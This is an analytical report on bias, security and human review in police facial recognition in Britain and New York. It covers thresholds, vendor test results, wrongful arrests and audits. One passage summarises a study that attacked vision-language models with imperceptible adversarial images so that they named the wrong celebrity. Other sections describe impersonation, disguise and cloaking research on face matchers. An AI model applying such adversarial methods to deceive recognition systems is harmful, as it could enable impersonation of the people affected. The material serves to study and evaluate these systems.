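Police leaders knew about the bias more than a year before the report came out. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024 the council learned that the system suggested more incorrect matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. It ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the decision because forces complained of getting fewer "investigative leads".

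The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. This looks like a heavy loss, but the figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. If m is the share of searches for people who are in the database, then

share with a potential match = m · TPIR + (1 − m) · FPIR

where TPIR is the true positive identification rate and FPIR the false positive identification rate. Very different situations fit the two percentages:

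- Suppose only 15% of searches were for people in the database. The higher threshold could have lowered the true positive rate from 99% to 93% and the false positive rate from 48% to zero. Police would have lost hardly any correct matches.
- Suppose 56% of searches were for people in the database and there were never any false positives. The true positive rate would have had to fall from 100% to 25%, so police would have lost three quarters of their correct matches.

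The truth is probably between these extremes. CCTV stills give lower scores than studio photographs, so a higher threshold surely removed some correct matches. Police could have settled the question by counting how many candidates their operators confirmed before and after the change, but the figures that Wilding and Boffey report from the documents do not include that count. A force that judges a setting by how many searches return a candidate will tend to prefer a low threshold, because false candidates count as leads until someone rules them out.

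The argument Wilding and Boffey describe was about bias and usefulness, but the reversal also affected security by making disguises less effective and making it easier for one person to match another's record.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold is now in use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police's setting the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. In the laboratory's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or to no threshold. In the year to March 2026, 74% of searches reportedly returned at least one possible match, which also suggests that the stricter setting has not come back.

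### The replies from the Home Office and Cognitec

The Home Office acknowledges that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results, but says this happens "in a limited set of circumstances". It points to the two stages of human review described earlier, and says that police treat results as intelligence rather than evidence. The laboratory did not test this review. By November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The number of people police had questioned after a wrong match is unknown.

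The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, and the police reissued training and guidance to operators. The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026. Under its November 2026 plans, forces are to adopt a new retrospective algorithm from 2027, so the old one has probably stayed in use longer than ministers expected.

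Cognitec responds that the police were using old software. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the company's marketing manager, Elke Oberg, says that several upgrades since the 2020 release of version 5.5 have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, and the current version is 5.9. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for its worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% for a 2024 one.

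This is an improvement, but NIST sets the threshold in that test to give an overall rate of 0.003%, and the newer rate for the worst group is still more than 160 times higher. Cognitec's reply also doesn't dispute the laboratory's findings about the version that police use. Grother lists old algorithms as a risk in their own right and recommends contracts that allow them to be replaced regularly.

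### A matcher with more room between the scores

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the Home Office's replacement on the same searches. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The highest-scoring stranger in each search scored between 1,077 and 3,051, while correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the system made no errors for any group.

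The group differences return outside this range. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the system found 97% of Asian, 95% of White and 93% of Black subjects. A comparison at similar overall false positive rates shows that the algorithm matters as well as the threshold.

| Group searched for | False positive rate, Cognitec at 0.80 | False positive rate, Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% |
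| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly across groups, and at this setting the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between them. Idemia's algorithm also missed nobody, while Cognitec's missed 1%.

The wider gap should also help against attackers. At a threshold of 3,500, nine out of ten correct matches score above 8,640, so most people trying to evade a match would have to lower their score by about 60%. In nine out of ten searches for people who aren't in the database, the highest-scoring stranger scores below 1,860 and would have to nearly double that score to match. These are only distances on the vendor's scale, and how much a calculated pattern moves an Idemia score remains to be tested.

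The perfect result may not hold for a larger database either. In the laboratory's figures, each tenfold reduction in false positives required raising the threshold by about 480 points. If the same pattern continues, a database 106 times larger would raise the highest score for a stranger from 3,051 to about 4,000, slightly above the lowest score for a correct match. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that police will again have to choose between false positives and missed matches, though with far fewer of each.

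### The trade-off on the street

For live facial recognition, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same 401 people walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. It tested a watchlist of 180,000 images, then scaled down the false alerts to estimate results for watchlists of more realistic sizes. The table gives its estimates for a watchlist of 18,000, with the rates for Black women at thresholds of 55 and 60 scaled in the same way.

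| Match threshold | Passes that produced the correct alert | False alerts, all subjects | False alerts, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |

If 50,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past, the system would give about 26 false alerts at a threshold of 50 and about 9 at 55. But the higher threshold would miss roughly 24 more of every 1,000 appearances by wanted people.

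National police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. The laboratory judged Corsight not equitable at a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, because the false alert rate for Black women exceeded that limit. It judged the same threshold equitable with 1,800 images, since a watchlist one tenth the size gives about one tenth as many false alerts. A force can therefore reduce false alerts by shortening its watchlist, without making evasion easier for the people who remain on it.

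The finding that Corsight is equitable at a threshold of 55, which some deployments use, calls for caution because it is based on only seven false alerts. These came from three people: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The rate for Black women therefore comes from one person. The National Physical Laboratory considers seven alerts too few to reveal a difference between groups and counts the result as equitable, but so small a sample can't show that the groups have equal rates.

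Conditions mattered about as much as ethnicity. The share of correct alerts ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day in Piccadilly Circus. The laboratory told its subjects not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. It acknowledges that some real passers-by avoid showing their faces, but it was measuring accuracy on faces the system could process. The 11% miss rate at a threshold of 55 is therefore a baseline that any disguise would increase.

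### NIST's results by group

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that differences between groups persisted in one-to-one tests of the newest products, while the leading developers changed. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it came first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests, including a search of 12 million people's mugshots, and was in the top tier for fairness in false positives. The fairness ranking is the vendor's own description, but it fits the British laboratory's findings.

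An average false match rate can hide large differences between demographic groups. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm that NIST tested falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The false match rate is also the chance that an impostor succeeds without any disguise, so the security of a given threshold can depend on both the impostor and the person being impersonated.

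Algorithms differ greatly in how much their false positive rates vary between demographic groups. In NIST's one-to-many test, one algorithm's rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, partly because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women. On the same database, another algorithm's rate for every group was within three times its rate for Eastern European women.

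NIST advises buyers to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives, rather than for the average. With the Cognitec software, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would cut false positives for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches. It would also raise missed matches across all groups from 10 to 26 per 1,000, and people trying to avoid a match would have to lower their similarity score by 0.05 less. With the Idemia software, a police force could make the same correction on the laboratory's images without missing anyone.

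## Are some groups of people easier to impersonate or less well protected?

The Cognitec software that British police use gives false matches for Black women far more often than for White men, even when nobody is attacking it. An attacker might therefore find it easier to impersonate a Black woman. Experiments support the narrower claim that impersonation is easier when the attacker and the target look alike, but there is much less evidence that whole groups are easier to attack.

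### What makes a face easy to imitate

To reach the match threshold τ, an impersonator who starts with a score of h against the target has to gain τ − h. If each unit of change to the picture raises the score by k, the attacker needs a change of roughly

δ = (τ − h) / k

Some groups may be easier to impersonate because the network separates their members less well. For example, if the match threshold is 0.6 and each unit of change raises the score by 0.1 (k = 0.1), an attacker needs 4 units of change in a group whose members score 0.2 against each other on average, but only 2 in a group where the average is 0.4.

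But k may also vary between groups. If it were only 0.05 in the second group, the attacker would need 4 units there too. An ordinary accuracy test reflects h but not k, so a group can have more false matches without being easier to attack on purpose.

### Attackers who resemble their targets

*Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (Li, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) measured how much noise a celebrity's photograph needed before a network mistook it for someone else. The network, VGG-Face, matched each picture to one of 2,622 celebrities, and the attacker knew its parameters. The paper measures noise as the typical change to each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255. People can easily see the noise once it exceeds about 2.

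The amount of noise needed varied widely from pair to pair. Michael Crichton's photograph needed 0.88 to pass for A.J. Buckley but 2.26 to pass for Boris Kodjoe. With noise limited to 2, Abbie Cornish, a young white woman, could pass for 58% of the people on the list. Aaron Yoo, whom the researchers describe as Asian, could pass for 17.7%, and A.R. Rahman, who is Indian, for 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that Cornish could pass for more people because the list was mostly white. Three attackers are too few to compare ethnic groups, but the explanation is plausible.

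A larger test used 100 young white men as attackers. With noise limited to 1.5, they succeeded against about 26% of other young white men, compared with 10% for randomly chosen pairs of celebrities. With the limit raised to 2, they succeeded against about 40% of young white women and of older white men, and 32% of young Black men. A difference in skin colour hindered the attack slightly more than a difference in sex or age.

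Every attacker in the group test was a young white man, so the results show only that it is harder to imitate someone from another group. They don't show whether Black men can imitate each other more easily than white men can imitate each other, as the hypothesis predicts.

The attack was fragile. When the same noise had to work on two photographs of the attacker, the success rate fell from 40% to 2%. None of 10,000 altered pictures made a second network identify the intended target. Huang's 2025 test of commercial services showed that attacks have since become much better at fooling unfamiliar networks. Huang's attack also worked best between people of the same gender with similar skin tones, so this part of the older finding has held up.

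In *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*, Saha and Sim (2022) looked for disguises that would not alarm a guard. Their software tried combinations of facial hair, scars, moles, glasses and expressions on pictures of three attackers (a South Asian man, a white woman and an East Asian woman) until one of three face matchers accepted the picture or the search failed. About 22% of the attempts to impersonate someone else succeeded. Two of the attackers then recreated successful disguises on their own faces and fooled a matcher in person.

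In a "break-in", the attacker tries to match anyone in the reference database. Break-ins succeeded more often when the database included someone of the attacker's gender and ethnicity, and when it was larger. Attackers who chose a victim of another gender or race failed. Every attempt at evasion, where the attacker's own picture was in the database, also failed.

Saha and Sim made only 20 attempts per database in this comparison, so a difference between, say, five successes and nine could easily be chance. But the direction of the difference fits NIST's formula for false positives, in which each additional lookalike adds a chance of a match. In a custody database that mirrors British arrests, a White attacker would therefore have the most lookalikes to choose from, even though Cognitec makes the fewest errors on White faces.

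### The Two-Face audit

Differences between groups can also grow when pictures get worse. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) tested how well services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ recognised a person's gender, age and smile after a free image editor had been used to add coloured grain, scatter pixels or imitate newsprint. These filters are crude and were not designed to fool a neural network. The audit didn't test whether the services could match two pictures of the same person, so it is only indirect evidence about impersonation.

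The table shows the gap in gender accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups for which each service did best and worst.

| Pictures | Amazon | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 celebrity pictures, unaltered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| The same pictures with coloured grain | 1.8 | 36.3 | 22.8 |
| 597 studio portraits, unaltered | 7.7 | 1.0 | 21.3 |
| The same portraits with a newsprint effect | 71.8 | 11.5 | 93.3 |

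In most of these comparisons, Black men or Black women had the lowest accuracy. Amazon's small gap on the grainy celebrity pictures doesn't show that the service was fair, because it found a face in only 20 of the 1,600. Similarly, some gaps in age estimation shrank because grain made the estimates poor for everyone. Face++'s gap on the celebrity pictures, for example, fell from 13.5 points to 4.3.

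The largest gaps are probably due in large part to gender. When a face is barely recognizable, a service may give nearly everyone the same label. In another test, of 88 people whose parents came from different ethnic groups, Amazon was 64 points less accurate for men than for women with the newsprint effect, while Face++ was 69 points less accurate for women than for men. Amazon had apparently begun to label most people as women, and Face++ to label most as men. Face++'s 93-point gap is between Latino men and Black women, so much of it may have the same cause.

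In the audit, Microsoft's service had a gap of one point on clean celebrity pictures and 36 points on grainy ones, so a buyer who tested only clean pictures would have seen almost no difference. The audit is still a useful warning, but the products have had five years to change, and the figures may not describe current versions.

### Results that point the other way

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) reports a result that contradicts the simple hypothesis. The researchers attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and asked them to name celebrities. They altered a photograph of each of ten celebrities to resemble each of the other nine, making 90 pictures, and changed no colour value by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They designed the changes on public networks, without access to the models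 they were attacking.

The four models that did identify people failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. They named the intended target in 22% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 54% for Grok 4.2. Impersonation worked better between people of the same gender, as in the earlier studies. It worked least often, at 23%, when a man impersonated a woman.

The results by ethnicity were less expected. Impersonation succeeded 62% of the time when both celebrities were white, and equally often when both were South Asian. Black celebrities were harder to impersonate and harder to pass off as someone else, and the success rate never exceeded 29% in any pairing that included one.

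Zhang and colleagues warn that their groups (three white, three Black and two South Asian celebrities) are too small for firm conclusions. The two South Asian celebrities make only two pairings, so four models giving one answer per pairing produce eight answers, and a single different answer would have moved the South Asian rate by 12 points. Pose, camera angle and the composition of the photographs may also have affected the results. Naming a celebrity is also a different task from comparing two embeddings with a threshold. The study is a reason to doubt that Black faces are always easier to attack, but it can't establish that they are safer.

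Success rates reveal little about group differences when an attack almost always works, because one group might still need a much smaller change than another. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) lists success rates of 96% to 100% across subsets labelled by gender or race, for an attacker who knows the network. The backdoor that Chen and colleagues built was similarly successful in every group they measured. Limiting the noise, as Li and colleagues did, is a better way to look for a difference.

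### Do spoof checks protect everyone equally?

A spoof check that accepts a photograph or mask of someone creates a security problem, because an impostor may get in under that person's name. A check can also reject the person's living face and lock them out, which is mainly an inconvenience, although a serious one for somebody who cannot reach their bank account.

*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile, June 2026) compared three networks on pictures of African, East Asian and Central Asian people. ResNet18 is a convolutional network. DeiT-S and ViT-Tiny are transformers, but only DeiT-S was pretrained on a large general image collection. The researchers then trained all three on African and East Asian faces and held back the Central Asian faces to test how the networks would handle an unfamiliar group.

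| Group and error | ResNet18 | DeiT-S | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| African, spoofs accepted | 0.29% | 0.60% | 1.26% |
| African, living people rejected | 0.38% | 0.73% | 1.45% |
| East Asian, spoofs accepted | 0.29% | 0.60% | 0.00% |
| East Asian, living people rejected | 0.18% | 0.47% | 0.81% |
| Central Asian, spoofs accepted | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Central Asian, living people rejected | 10.44% | 2.89% | 2.04% |

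Only ViT-Tiny shows a clear security gap between the two familiar groups. It accepted about one spoof in 80 for African subjects and none for East Asian subjects. Its overall accuracy was 96.5%, well above ResNet18's 90.2%, so comparing averages alone would miss its less equal results. ViT-Tiny was also unstable, because restarting its training could lower its accuracy to 92% and might change the gap.

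The 83% reduction in bias that Ntung and colleagues highlight for DeiT-S, from 0.75 percentage points to 0.13, compares two different measures. The 0.75 is a gap in accuracy from an earlier study of another kind of detector, while the 0.13 is a gap in the average of the two error rates shown in the table. On the second measure, ResNet18 had a slightly smaller gap than DeiT-S, at 0.10. Their table also shows DeiT-S accepting 0.6% of spoofs from the African group, although they write that it accepted none.

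The advantage of DeiT-S was that it rejected fewer live faces from the unfamiliar group, Central Asians. It rejected about one in 35, while ResNet18 rejected one in ten. Neither model accepted any Central Asian spoofs, so unfamiliarity led to people being locked out but not to more impersonation. The researchers brightened pictures of African subjects more strongly and gave them more contrast, which would be hard to copy in practice because a real system would first have to work out who belongs to which group.

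The June study has no results by gender, but a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues does. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google staff, describes that study, which combined six datasets and tested five detectors. At strict settings, the share of living people that a detector wrongly rejected differed by up to 6 percentage points between men and women. It differed by up to 30 points between people with and without a fringe covering part of the forehead, so a hairstyle could matter more than gender.

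That study did not compare how many spoofs the detectors accepted for each group. Kleidermacher and colleagues regard this as an important omission, because accepting a spoof can do more harm than rejecting a genuine customer. So there is evidence that spoof checks inconvenience men and women unequally, but much less about whether accepted spoofs put one group at greater risk.

### Who can hide?

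Cloaking photographs before posting them may protect minorities less well. Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* that networks group embeddings by demographic, which makes cloaking less useful for faces in minority groups. People in these groups need a larger change to their photographs to get the same protection, and a larger change is more likely to spoil the picture.

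Cloaking could work less well for people whose faces resemble many others, because many cloaks move a picture's embedding towards that of another person. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the cloaked picture's embedding has to be at least 53 degrees away from its owner's to avoid a match. If the other person has a similarity of 0.1 to the owner, their embedding is 84 degrees away, and the cloak has to move the picture 63% of the way there. If the similarity is 0.5, the other person is only 60 degrees away, and the cloak has to move it 89% of the way. Choosing a less similar person would avoid this problem, but the picture might then have to change more visibly.

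Crowded embeddings could therefore harm the same people in two ways, by making them easier to confuse with each other and harder to hide. The evidence that these people are harder to hide is more direct than the evidence that they are easier to impersonate deliberately.

### Does closing one gap close the other?

A small accuracy gap between groups on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee a small gap under attack, as Microsoft's results in the Two-Face audit show. Conversely, the backdoor by Chen and colleagues worked about equally well on groups whose accuracy on ordinary pictures was very different. Neither experiment tested a police matcher, but together they show that one kind of test can't stand in for the other.

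A higher threshold reduces false matches and makes impersonation harder, but it doesn't address differences in k, the effect of each unit of change on the score. Retraining a network to spread out a crowded group should lower h, which would reduce accidental matches and require a larger change from an impersonator. Retraining might also make cloaking more effective for that group.

Retraining could also make the scores more sensitive to small changes, in which case attacks would become little or no harder. In the earlier example, lowering h from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles the change an attacker needs if k stays at 0.1. If k also doubles, the attacker still needs only 2 units, although the group now has fewer false matches. To find out which happens, researchers would have to attack the same matcher before and after retraining and record the smallest successful change for each group.

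## Do human checks catch wrong or manipulated matches?

When tests reveal errors or bias in face recognition, police bodies point to the people who check its results. In its summary of the Cognitec test, the Home Office wrote that police are confident their training and working practices "protect the public from the identified bias". British procedure puts two people, an operator and an investigating officer, between a search and an arrest. After a live alert, the officer on the street must have reasonable grounds before arresting anyone, according to the Home Office factsheet.

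### Why a wrong candidate looks right

Suppose one person in a million looks enough like a suspect to fool a careful detective. If witnesses name ten possible suspects, the chance that one of them is such a lookalike is about 1 in 100,000. A database of 19 million pictures, if each showed a different person, would contain about 19 lookalikes, and the software is designed to put them at the top of the list. The same detective then has a far harder comparison to make.

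The chance that a search for someone who is absent sends a wrong name to investigators is

P(wrong name) = P(software returns a stranger) × P(reviewer accepts that stranger)

The second factor is the reviewer's error rate on the strangers who remain after the software has removed those who look obviously different. A reviewer who rejects 99% of randomly chosen strangers might reject a much smaller share of these.

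The candidate list can also omit the offender even when police have photographed them before. Computer Weekly quotes a Scottish review which found that the national database's search function could not use "a sizeable portion" of Scotland's custody images, because a software fault had saved them too small and compression had further reduced their quality. If the offender's picture is one of these, every candidate on the list is wrong, and the reviewer sees no warning on the screen.

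### How accurately people match strangers

Most people recognise a friend even in a bad photograph, which may make them overconfident about recognising strangers. Bruce and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, showed volunteers a good-quality picture of a man next to ten similar faces. Volunteers picked him about 70% of the time when he was among the ten, but still picked someone about 30% of the time when he was absent.

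Experience alone doesn't seem to make people much better at catching wrong matches. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and long-serving officers did no better than recent recruits.

The experiment closest to a police search used lists of faces that an algorithm had drawn from a large passport database. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports that students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who have much more training and mentoring, were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

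Police forces can fairly cite the accuracy of forensic examiners in defence of human checks. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate how sure they were that two pictures showed the same person. Each person's score was the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen matching pair above a randomly chosen non-matching one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median score was 0.93 for examiners and 0.68 for students. But the examiners had three months and could use their own tools, while the students worked in a single session, and an officer deciding whether to stop a passer-by has only moments.

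Small error rates still matter at the scale of British searches. According to the CaraComp figures given earlier, about 215,600 searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. Police don't publish how often the right person is missing from the lists of possible matches, or how often operators then wrongly accept someone else, so I have invented both rates for illustration. If the right person was missing from a quarter of the lists, and operators wrongly accepted someone in one of every 20 such cases, investigators would have received about 2,700 wrong names.

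### How a suggestion changes the judgement

A reviewer usually sees two faces along with a hint about the answer. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) labeled pairs of faces as showing the same person or two different people. Most labels were right, as they would be with a good algorithm. In all three experiments, people judged pairs less accurately when the label was wrong.

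*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) examined why people judge a pair of faces differently when it is already labelled a match or a non-match. Volunteers could tell matching and non-matching pairs apart equally well with and without labels, so they were still paying attention to the faces. The labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. The effect was the same whether volunteers believed the label came from a computer or a person.

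In effect, a reviewer has a match threshold too. Let c be the resemblance the reviewer requires. Suppose that the resemblance they perceive varies with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for different people and 2 for the same person. Then

wrong acceptances = 1 − Φ(c)

wrong rejections = Φ(c − 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. With c at 1, the reviewer makes 16% of each kind of error. If a suggested match lowers c to 0.5, wrong acceptances rise to 31% and wrong rejections fall to 7%. The numbers are invented, but the direction is the one that Howard and colleagues found. It is a bad direction for this job, since every face on a candidate list arrives as a suggested match and the reviewer is there to reject the wrong ones.

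A second reviewer may receive an even stronger hint. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society* (2025), Greco describes a New York search. The software returns up to 250 ranked candidates, and a detective picks one, whether it ranks first or two hundredth. A supervisor is then told the choice and asked whether they agree. Greco is a defence lawyer, and his account is critical of the process. But if he is right, the supervisor is mostly judging a colleague's conclusion, and would be a better check if they reviewed the list without knowing the detective's choice.

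### Manipulations a reviewer might notice

Human review works best against attacks that fool the network but would not fool a person. An operator would reject the backdoor's match between Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, described earlier, and the match between a young woman wearing patterned glasses and an elderly man. An attacker who expects a human check would have to choose a target who already looks similar, and that similarity also makes many calculated attacks succeed.

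Morphs are harder to spot because a photograph that blends two people resembles both. Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, made high-quality morphs and found that people made many errors when trying to detect them. Training didn't improve their results, and a simple computer model did better.

Against evasion, the reviewer is no help at all unless the search still returns a list with the right person somewhere on it.

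### Edited photographs and borrowed faces

Police officers are responsible for some of the best-documented manipulation of police facial recognition searches. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology described it in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), which is based largely on New York police documents. *The NYPD uses altered images in its facial recognition system*, a news article on her findings, reports that officers searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because a suspect reportedly looked like him. The search produced a match, and police later arrested that person for petty theft.

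Such a search finds people who look like Harrelson. If the thief's own picture has a similarity of 0.5 to Harrelson's, any stranger in the database who scores 0.6 will rank above him. The reviewer needs to compare the candidates with the original picture of the thief, which was too poor to search with. Comparing them more carefully with Harrelson doesn't fix the problem.

Garvie also found that officers edited probe images by replacing an open mouth with a closed one from a different photograph, pasting in open eyes, and mirroring half a face to make a whole one. Unlike brightening a picture, which changes only how existing information appears, pasting in a stranger's eyes adds information about the wrong person. Officers had also combined photographs of two people they thought looked alike into a single probe, which is a morph like those used in passport fraud. By the simplified calculation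 given earlier, an equal blend scores at least 0.71 against each of the two people in it, even if neither is the suspect. At least half a dozen American police departments allowed searches with artists' sketches.

These searches could produce a false match without anyone intending it. They still affect the software much as an attack would, because the embedding no longer comes from the face of the person the police are looking for. An officer who wanted to produce a particular name could use the same tools and would leave much the same traces.

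Editing also hinders audits. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* says that New York's police inspector general could not audit the search process in 2022, partly because the department altered the pictures investigators submitted. An auditor needs the original, the edited version and a record of what changed. Greco told the City Council in 2025 that officers still "photoshop" pictures to make a result more likely.

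Rules on altering search images vary by place. Since 2021, Washington State law has prohibited police from searching with a sketch or other manually produced image. It also bans substantial alterations that don't fit how the supplier meant the software to work. This leaves room for cropping a photo or marking the eyes by hand, but probably not for replacing the mouth with an actor's.

### What British inspectors found

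In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate found that officers sometimes placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Police did not always record their use of the software, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

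The last finding affects accuracy as well as privacy. Each photograph that police should have deleted is another face that a search can wrongly return, and it may belong to someone who was never convicted.

The phrase "in some cases" does not show how widespread the problem is. An inspection can establish that officers skipped checks, but measuring how often this led to harm would require a count of candidates later proved wrong, and missing records make that count difficult. The finding does undermine the Home Office's confidence in established practice, because the inspectorate was examining the same safeguard the ministry had relied on. Wilding and Boffey revealed that police leaders had meanwhile gone back to a lower threshold because forces wanted more leads. This gave reviewers more wrong candidates to reject.

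The inspectorate had not always stressed caution, and in 2025 it urged forces to make full use of retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, reached similar conclusions from its own audits. In March, it explained that it had looked at retrospective searches in Leicestershire, where the force wasn't using live recognition at the time. Its August report covered five forces. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, forces complied better with the rules for live recognition than with those for retrospective searches. This may be because the public can see the signs and vans used in live deployments, but not a search made from a desk.

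The regulator asked for clearer senior oversight, better training and records of where images come from and who receives them. It also told forces to check that their systems are accurate. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* quotes the regulator's judgement that forces met expected standards in some areas but "compliance remains inconsistent overall".

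In one British case, both checks failed to catch a wrong match. Police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton over a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. They held him for almost ten hours. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, who Choudhury says looked ten years younger. An operator and an investigator should each have compared the two faces before the arrest. Choudhury is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police.

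### The audit in New York

New York City's watchdog, the Department of Investigation, published its audit the same month. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that the police department's Facial Identification Section ran about 26,000 face analyses in 2025. Under the department's rules, a second member of the team must look at a match and a supervisor must approve it before detectives receive it.

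About a third of searches by a different unit, the Intelligence Division, went without the supervisor's review. The article's headline applies this share to the 26,000 searches, but the Facial Identification Section ran those, so the number of unreviewed searches is probably much smaller. The audit also doesn't show how many of the unreviewed matches were wrong, and a signature on the other matches doesn't prove that anyone checked them.

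The finding supports an earlier complaint about the same division. In its letter *2025 08 25 NYPD POST Act Violations*, the Legal Aid Society (2025) accused the department of bypassing its own face recognition policies. According to Particle News' *City watchdog urged to probe NYPD facial recognition after wrongful arrest*, the society alleges that an Intelligence Division unit avoided the required paperwork and had other agencies, including the fire department, run searches for it. Requiring review in one office offers little protection if officers can ask another office to run the same search.

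An NYPD deputy commissioner told the City Council in February 2025 that officers had not always followed the department's surveillance policies (citymeetings.nyc, *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches*, 2025). The department's current policy provides for withdrawing access from staff whose duties no longer require it (NYPD, *Facial Recognition*, 2026). That would limit misuse by insiders, but not by those who still need access for their work.

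### From a video to two days in jail

Trevis Williams's case shows how a wrong candidate can get past several checks in a row. A woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery worker had exposed himself to her in February 2025. According to The New York Times, police ran a grainy security camera image through facial recognition software, which returned six possible matches, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. An examiner chose Williams, whose mugshot was on file.

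His height should have ruled him out at that point. "The guy they were looking for was [5-foot-6], and I'm 6-2," he said, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A face search does not compare height, so only a person could have noticed the eight-inch difference. But detectives put his photograph in a line-up, and the woman picked him.

To an investigator, the line-up probably looked like independent confirmation. Suppose a witness picks the real offender 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect with no special resemblance 5% of the time. If the detective thought guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand, a pick raises the probability of guilt to

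0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

But the software chose this suspect for his resemblance to the man on the video. If a witness would pick such a lookalike 40% of the time, the probability is only

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 60%

These percentages are also invented, but they show how the line-up can repeat the software's mistake, making one error look like two pieces of evidence.

Police arrested Williams in April, and he spent two days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in July, after phone data indicated that he had been somewhere else. According to Particle News, the department says it never makes an arrest on a face recognition match alone. That may be true here, since officers also had the witness, but the policy would not have protected Williams because the witness's choice depended on the match.

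### How many wrongful arrests are known

The United States has no official count of wrongful arrests after a face recognition match. In *Arrested by AI* (January 2025), MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer of The Washington Post identified eight. Two later cases, Williams's and a Tennessee grandmother's, bring the total to at least ten by late 2026. Authorities jailed the grandmother for nearly six months, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. She is white, unlike most of the people in the known cases.

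The ten known cases are few compared with the 26,000 analyses that one New York unit performed in a single year, but ten is a minimum. A case becomes known only if the arrested person or their lawyer learns that police used the software and someone proves that the match was wrong. The count would not include people who plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, or people whom officers question and release.

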